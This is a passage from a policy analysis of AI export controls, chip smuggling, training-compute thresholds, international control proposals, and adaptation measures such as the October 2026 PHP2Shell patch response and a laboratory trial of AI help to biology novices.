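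China's government faces no comparable obstacle in its courts. Some of the export controls it proposed on 16 October 2026 apply to technologies that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers installing a restricted model abroad but not foreigners' use of one through a website, app or API. The American order against Anthropic in June, by contrast, restricted foreigners' access to models that stayed on American computers.

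The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, but new open-source exports would still go through the simpler licensing procedure. The draft could therefore let officials stop a model before it is first published. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, within weeks of the draft.

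## Controls on chips and computing power

A government that can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights can still try to limit the chips that developer trains on. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Of the things needed to build AI, chips are the most like uranium, because few companies can make them and nobody can copy them over the internet. A developer that wants ten times the computing power also needs roughly ten times as many chips.

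### The chip supply chain

Making an AI chip takes several companies in different countries. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy but has no factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon and cost around $200 million each. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

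| Step | Leading suppliers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | 90% of AI chips (2025) |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 90% of the most advanced chips (2025) |
| EUV lithography | ASML, in the Netherlands | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nearly all |

The figure for Nvidia comes from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's share of all AI computing power is lower because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. TSMC makes those chips too, though. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship any EUV machines to China.

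Most finished chips go to a few owners. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, along with large buildings and its own electrical substation. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that satellites will easily find undeclared data centres. But satellites could not detect eight H100s in a basement, which draw only about as much power as an electric shower.

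### Export controls on chips

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

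Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China that met the limits. The US government blocked one of these, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. China then restricted imports of it. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) let BIS approve sales of a stronger class of chip case by case. The rule capped shipments of each product to China at half the number sold for use in the United States and required buyers to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), though some approved chips may never ship. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November despite these approvals.

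These reversals make it hard to judge what a steady policy would have achieved. They also gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. Before the April 2025 ban, China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

A Chinese company can also buy through a foreign subsidiary. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips would be located. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if exporters report the shipments.

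### Customer checks by cloud companies

Until that rule, a Chinese company could usually rent chips it was not allowed to buy, as long as the chips stayed outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly through domestic companies and foreign cloud services.

A data centre abroad now needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), at one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until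 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

A limit of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, is low enough to affect most serious AI companies but high enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H100. At that rate, 760 H100s could train V3 in five months, or a model with as much compute as the much stronger Kimi K2.5 in about nine months. The limit therefore seriously hinders training at the frontier but does little to stop developers from matching an older model.

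Renting out computing power has an advantage over selling chips as a form of control, because the provider can cut off a customer it discovers is a front. The provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and can ask for company records, but it usually can't see what the customer is training without inspecting confidential code and data. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

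### Checking where a chip is

A licence records where a chip should go, and location verification would check whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places could narrow down the location. The delay shows only roughly where the chip is, but that can be enough to establish that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing.

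*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends adding such features to the software built into chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require them. A smuggler could disconnect or tamper with a chip, but it would then stop responding, which would be a reason to investigate. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

Building chips that can report their location to the US government has a commercial cost, because buyers in any country may reasonably worry that Washington could one day control the chips as well. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including that it could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

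### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under an arms embargo remained shut out. Every other country had a quota, which Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) puts at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that promised to protect the chips could get up to twice as much.

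The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Developers would have needed permission to send them to many countries, with an exception for companies from allied countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The controls also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. They might have kept copies of frontier models out of badly protected data centres, but they would not have stopped anyone from publishing a model, because they did not apply to open-weight models.

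Chip companies and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the earlier rule, including its control on weights. As a result, nobody knows whether the quotas would have worked. They would probably have made smuggling through small markets harder, since a country that suddenly ordered 100,000 chips would have stood out. They would also have limited how much computing power about 120 countries, most of them friendly, could have.

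### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods:

- Counting chips that left legitimate channels. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, then assumes that the authorities and reporters detect about a quarter of smuggling. The result is 530,000.
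- Counting chips on sale in China. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the volume each sells, then adds an allowance for sales that bypass dealers. The result is 700,000.

CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. Epoch AI based its count of dealers partly on the CNAS model, which weakens the support this agreement provides. Trade records offer more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling, but rarely by this much.

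The controls make chips more expensive. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the original price. If the cost of a given capability falls 3.9-fold a year, paying double for everything sets a buyer back by only about six months.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the investigation.

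The inquiry became a political scandal in November 2026. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after revelations that included a relationship with a woman who worked at Megaspeed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the department stopped its inquiry after the lawyer intervened. The joint statement describes a normal transfer to prosecutors, doesn't mention a lawyer and, as EconoTimes noted, doesn't accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Members of Congress have asked for the records.

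On 8 December, prosecutors announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed. They allege that Shao and others diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), the group kept non-working replicas to show American inspectors after the real servers had left. A signed reply from each chip would have been much harder to fake. No court has ruled on the allegations. Epoch AI counted Megaspeed's missing chips separately from those in an earlier $2.5 billion case involving the server maker Supermicro, but the new charges suggest the two sets may overlap, which would lower Epoch AI's count.

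The government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations by mid-November. The charges may deter some traders, but they also show that investigators usually act after the chips have gone. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Chinese universities on an American trade blacklist also obtained Nvidia chips.

### China's own chips

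Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) expect American pressure to speed up the shift to those suppliers. Global Times is a state-run newspaper with an interest in portraying the controls as futile, but Chinese chipmakers do gain customers when they lose their strongest foreign competitor.

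Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered around a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In a September 2026 forecast, Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

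The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment seem to restrict China more than the controls on finished chips do. A smuggler can move a server in a lorry, but an EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs regular service from ASML. The memory controls could become less effective if Chinese companies learn to make good high-bandwidth memory. The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, as Huawei did when it got processors from TSMC through an intermediary.

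### Training-compute thresholds

Governments also use computing power to decide which models a rule covers, as with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American one of 10^26.

Such thresholds are easy to apply because a simple formula gives the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). Calculating this total doesn't require running a test or agreeing on what counts as dangerous, and a regulator can check it roughly against the number of chips used and how long they ran.

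*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises governments to keep a way to update the number or replace the measure. This is essential when a threshold targets a fixed capability, because better algorithms reduce the compute that capability needs. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP in 2026, this costs $8 million, and 20 developers are willing to spend that much. The compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year and the cost 3.9-fold. The table shows two assumptions about how many more developers join in as the cost falls.

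| Year | Threshold needed | Cost of reaching it | Developers, if a tenfold price cut brings ten times as many | Developers, if it brings about three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | $8 million | 20 | 20 |
| 2027 | 3.6 × 10^24 | $2.1 million | 78 | 39 |
| 2028 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $530,000 | 300 | 78 |
| 2029 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $130,000 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^23 | $35,000 | 4,600 | 300 |

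If a regulator leaves the training compute threshold at 10^25 operations, it will miss developers who reach a dangerous capability with a sixtieth of that compute. If it lowers the threshold each year to include them, it must supervise hundreds or thousands of developers by 2030, including many whose models are harmless.

### Computing power at the time of use

A threshold on training compute also does not count the computing power a model uses on each task, which can improve its results, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. The threshold has to count the later stages of training, in which models practise solving problems, because developers are putting more computing power into them.

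Chip controls limit this use of computing power only when someone needs a lot of it. A model like DeepSeek-V3 takes about 74 billion operations to produce one token. A long cyberattack that used ten million tokens would take about 7 × 10^17 operations, less than a four-millionth of what it took to train the model. A criminal who already has the weights can rent that much computing power for a few dollars. A state that wanted to run millions of such attacks would need about as much computing power as the original training run, so a shortage of chips would hold it back.

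### Training across many sites

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights. Newer methods need much less communication. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, in which each group of chips takes hundreds of training steps on its own before the groups combine their results. The start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers in five countries. The training run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of what DeepSeek used for V3, so it is weak evidence that the method would work at the frontier.

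Spreading chips across sites makes them harder to detect but doesn't reduce the number needed. A training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would occupy around 260 sites of 760 H100s each for 90 days, even with no loss of efficiency. A developer hiding such a run would have to buy or rent nearly 200,000 chips unnoticed. Training a model like V3 would take only two such sites for about 11 weeks.

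The November rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether sites that exchange results only occasionally would count. A Chinese company could also rent from several unconnected providers, each below the limit and unaware of the others. BIS would have to combine their customer records to detect this.

### Agreements between states

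American controls depend on American suppliers and allies, and China has a strong incentive to get around them. Several proposals would instead have the United States and China control chips jointly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the two powers' dealings with each other separately from their shared interest in disarming terrorists. It expects each power to deter the other from seeking sole control of superintelligent AI. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. Both would control chips to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, trusted buyers would report every resale, and officials would visit data centres more often. Tamper-evident cameras would help confirm that the declared chips were still there.

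Most of this surveillance would fall on chip sellers and data centres, which are used to audits. The greater drawback is the risk that one government mistakes an ordinary data centre for part of a bid for dominance and attacks it. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules.

Their case for chip control relies on a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance. This is good evidence that more compute makes a better model at a given time, but poor evidence that denying terrorists large clusters will keep them from gaining a given capability. Kimi K2.5, for example, far outperformed the original GPT-4 with less than a third of the compute.

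A second approach would give the job to an international agency. If it worked like the IAEA, inspectors would count chips and check what they had been used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. A sample of 300 chips out of 100,000 would include at least one from an illegal run 95% of the time if the run used 1,000 chips, but only about 2% of the time if it used eight.

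Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement the same year, based partly on international aviation. An international body would certify countries instead of companies. Its auditors would check whether a government had adopted and enforced the agreed standards for civilian AI, and military AI would be excluded. Certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. The United States and China would have to let outsiders judge their regulators, but could keep foreign inspectors away from their companies. This makes the arrangement easier to accept, but it also makes abuse easier, because a government could pass the audit while overlooking violations by a favoured company.

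The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, proposes much stricter controls. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what OpenAI used for the first GPT-4, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP. Countries would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which are worth about $500,000 in total, into monitored facilities. They would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient.

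MIRI would limit research because algorithmic progress makes its computing thresholds less effective. At the rate that DeepSeek achieved, 16 H100s would need about six years to perform 10^24 operations. After four more years of average algorithmic progress, the same chips could match the result in about five weeks. To keep the thresholds useful, MIRI would have to stop that progress or lower the thresholds until they cover ordinary computers.

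Under this treaty, the United States would give up most of what its leading companies do, and China would accept inspections while it is behind in chips. Both would have to monitor universities and small firms as well as large data centres, and track what researchers study and publish. American courts might not allow some of this. The treaty also expects its members to act against countries that refuse to join, if necessary by disabling their data centres. These demands are easier to justify if MIRI is right about extinction than if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks. Even then, both governments would have to be convinced of the danger at roughly the same time.

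### What limiting chips can achieve

These controls affect frontier models and cheaper ones differently because the number of chips needed differs so much. Training a model the size of Grok 4 in 90 days, at DeepSeek's rate of computation per chip, would take about 196,000 H100s. The hypothetical $5 million model, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would need about 2,300.

Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, smuggled chips amount to 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train more than 120 of the smaller models at the same time. They would support only one training run the size of Grok 4's, and only if a single developer could gather most of them in one place or connect them efficiently. Chip controls can therefore limit who reaches the frontier, and they have probably helped keep Chinese developers some months behind it. It is uncertain how much of that lag the controls explain, because Chinese companies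 also differ from American ones in funding and experience. The controls may also help guard against loss of control over AI, if that danger first appears in the largest models.

Controls on chips and computing power did not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from producing models that can build exploits, and they do less to limit any given capability each year. At the average rate of algorithmic progress, matching the smaller model's abilities in 2030 would require about 40 H100s, which fit in five ordinary servers.

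## Using the time that restrictions buy

Chip controls, licences and staged release can delay the spread of a dangerous capability. The delay reduces harm only if people use it to prepare. Toner wants policy on misuse to make the most of this adaptation buffer, the time before the capability spreads.

### When a buffer starts and ends

A buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability or a developer demonstrates it, and ends when the capability is widely available. The buffer between Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM-5.3, for example, lasted less than five months.

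Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Limited restrictions can delay its end, which is why she values the existing lag between closed models and comparable open-weight ones. Better forecasting can make it start earlier. For example, trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task can give warning before the help becomes substantial.

A forecast also has to get the speed of progress right. Models would take two years to go from one-hour cyber tasks to eight-hour ones at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, but 14 months at the rate it estimated three months later. A power company that had planned on the first estimate would have had ten months less to prepare than it expected.

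Restrictions also give defenders less time to prepare for attacks by governments that can steal weights or train their own models. Measuring that time up to the first open-weight release therefore overstates how long defenders have against the most capable attackers.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish two responses to a dangerous capability. Capability-modifying interventions, such as licences, refusals and staged release, change what models can do or who can use them. Adaptation reduces the harm from a capability, taking its existence and spread as given.

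Restrictions become less feasible as the number of developers grows. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. They still want restrictions, including staged release, but alongside adaptation.

Adaptation can act at three points. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage when one does. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to attack a regional power company:

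| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The group looks for a way into the company's network | Avoidance: cross-border policing, and monitoring that catches intruders early |
| Initial harm | It gets in and shuts down substations | Defence: AI tools that find and repair flaws first, and warnings from other companies |
| Wider damage | Hospitals and water pumps lose power | Remedy: backup generators, a rehearsed restart of the grid, and compensation |

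All of these measures work whichever model the group uses. Their effects also multiply, so if avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage, the expected harm falls to an eighth. In practice the measures can fail together. For example, a power cut may also disable the phones that repair crews rely on.

For each new capability, society has to assess the risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". They note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after these were widely understood, and AI is moving much faster.

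### Patches and the time attackers need

A software flaw stays dangerous until its developer writes a patch and each owner installs it. Between the patch's release and its installation, attackers can learn from it where to look, as GLM-5.3 did from the Firefox fixes.

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that critical infrastructure sometimes goes without patches for years or decades. Operators can't always stop a plant to update it. Some of their software comes from companies that no longer exist, and some equipment works only with old versions of software. Browsers such as Chrome update often and are much less exposed.

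A simple model shows how this interacts with faster attackers. Suppose a share u of systems never gets a patch, and the owners of the rest install it at a steady rate, after T days on average. If attackers need D days to build a working exploit, the share of systems still exposed when they finish is

u + (1 − u) × e^(−D/T)

| Share never patched | Average time to install | Exposed if attackers need 30 days | Exposed if attackers need 4 days |
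|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 7 days | 51% | 78% |
| 10% | 7 days | 11% | 61% |

Quick installation protects nearly every system that can get a patch when attackers are slow, but most systems are still exposed, even in the best of these cases, when attackers need only four days. Owners then also need protection that doesn't depend on a patch, such as taking equipment off the internet or watching for intruders.

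### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, provided a test of this kind. The flaws, which security researchers call PHP2Shell, could let an attacker with no account run code on a web server.

In 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in years, a developer fixing one of the auditors' findings first noticed that PHP might corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to turn this into an attack, and every proposed repair risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team worked by consensus, struggled to choose a repair, and stopped and restarted the work over many months. The foundation, a non-profit that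 pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay a "structural failure".

AI-assisted audits showed how serious the problem was. Through its Patch the Planet programme, OpenAI gives open-source projects access to cyber models it otherwise restricts (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026). The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July, and on 11 August it reported an attack that needed no special conditions. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security firm Wiz did so on 24 August. The patches took ten weeks, even though the foundation made the repair its top priority and its staff eventually worked on it around the clock.

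The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their reference numbers began circulating online. The foundation moved the release forward a day, to 21 October, but couldn't publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports two further mistakes that the foundation described. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, then released software containing it early on 21 October, so attackers could study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment.

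Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The new patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, because the project no longer repairs older versions. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak, so somebody may have found them independently or heard about them early. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) (the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency).

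At least one attack succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security firm Dream observed on 25 October, four days after the patches. The attackers, whom Dream suspects of links to China, took full control of 25 servers in four countries, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The servers were firewalls running PHP 8.0, a version the project no longer repairs. On the attackers' computers, Dream found Anthropic's coding tool and a hacking platform set up to use models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which suggests that AI helped but doesn't show how much. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports no wave of successful attacks on ordinary websites.

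The repairs were also incomplete. Two days after the release, another PHP flaw became public, and the fix was not ready until November (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one that remained because the first PHP2Shell fix had not fully worked (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

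The episode is evidence that early access for defenders can work. Researchers using restricted models gave PHP's developers ten weeks to prepare, and the damage was far smaller than many had feared. This was partly luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Finding the flaws was also not the main difficulty, because the developers had known about part of the problem since 2024 and needed a working attack to make them choose a repair.

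Ten weeks is long compared with the extra time that restrictions have provided so far. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights nearly eight weeks before the patches were ready, so attackers could download a model that builds exploits while the PHP team was still working. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could have found these particular flaws.

Secrecy is also hard to keep when many organisations need to prepare. If fifty of them know about a flaw and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is almost 40%. Telling fewer organisations would lower that risk but leave more systems unprotected on the day of release.

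### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, a person with good advice still has to do the laboratory work. To test how much AI models help with it, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together modelled the work of making a virus from genetic material.

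Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times.

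The trial is good evidence that models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have missed a doubling of the completion rate about seven times in ten.

The trial's most important limit is that its models were more than a year old by late 2026, so only a new trial could show whether the result still holds. Hong and colleagues also gave participants a laboratory to work in, so the trial doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain one.

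### Materials and skills after models spread

Someone with a copy of a capable model still needs DNA, cells, equipment and laboratory experience to make a pathogen. Nobody can download these, so checks such as DNA screening can remain useful after restrictions on models have failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose several measures of this kind in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments could screen DNA orders and track access to dangerous materials. They could also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find out which checks fail. These measures would offer protection whether someone had learned the techniques at a university or from a model.

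Skill is harder to govern than materials because a licence can't stop people from learning. Lack of skill has been an obstacle, as Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological programme shows, but better models may help novices get past the mistakes that stopped study participants in 2025. Controls on materials will stay effective for longer if they also cover contract laboratories and benchtop synthesisers.

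Some defences work even when nobody knows who the attacker is or what they have made. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. But a universal flu vaccine could take many years to develop, far longer than the buffers seen so far in cybersecurity.

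### Resilience or denial

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main response to misuse. They argue that restriction depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws by feeding software enormous numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at this, and anyone, including criminals, could download them. Defenders benefited more because they used the same tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

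They accept that such transitions can be rough. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. The comparison with fuzzers also has a weakness, because a fuzzer finds flaws but leaves a person to turn them into attacks, while the best current models can do both. The PHP case suggests that defenders may struggle to fix flaws as quickly as AI finds them.

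*Superintelligence Strategy* reaches a different conclusion about catastrophic attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let a technology spread if it favours defenders, but restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause large-scale harm. They put engineered pathogens in the second group because a virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. They also include attacks on infrastructure, because an attacker needs only one flaw and damaged equipment, such as a burnt-out transformer, can take years to replace. They note that the United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War but never built a shield that could stop every missile.

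Gaining time to build defences is a strong reason to want restrictions, but it doesn't make them enforceable. The argument is most persuasive in biology, where a defence may come too late and filtering a model's training data removes little that most users want. It is less persuasive in cybersecurity, where capable models are already public and some software can be repaired within days. Old equipment in power stations and hospitals is difficult to protect because defence is slow and restrictions have already begun to fail.

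Toner agrees that adaptation might not be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end a buffer even if no one released a new model.

Critics and supporters of nonproliferation disagree less in practice than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two rather than permanent denial. The two sides would still disagree about how intrusive restrictions should be allowed to become if defenders need more time than that.

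If hospitals need three years to replace vulnerable equipment and the buffer lasts six months, they will be exposed for two and a half years. Doubling the buffer would shorten this to two years, while halving the replacement time would shorten it to one. When defences take this long to put in place, speeding them up can reduce exposure more than extending restrictions.

### Who pays for defences

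The burden of a restriction falls mainly on the AI developer and its customers. The burden of building resilience is spread among many organisations, including schools, hospitals and small firms with little money for security. Many of them also benefit when others pay for repairs, so each has a reason to wait.

PHP depended on a mix of donors. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded the 2024 audit, and OpenAI's programme supported the audit that revealed the full danger. The foundation says that without its own funding, several people could not have worked on the repair full-time. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team published 15 flaws and had to work through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI has made such reports much easier to write, but a person still makes every decision about them. Constantin's *A structural failure*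 (2026) reports that the foundation now wants the companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security.

Governments have sometimes acted early. Before AI models were good at finding flaws, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, ran a competition to develop AI tools to protect critical infrastructure. But Narayanan and Kapoor call the overall American record on resilience underwhelming. They think one reason is that building resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, any of which can stall. A president can restrict a company much more easily, and the company bears most of the cost.

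The record in biology is similar. In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer period for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, but the new American rule on buying DNA will not take full effect until October 2027.
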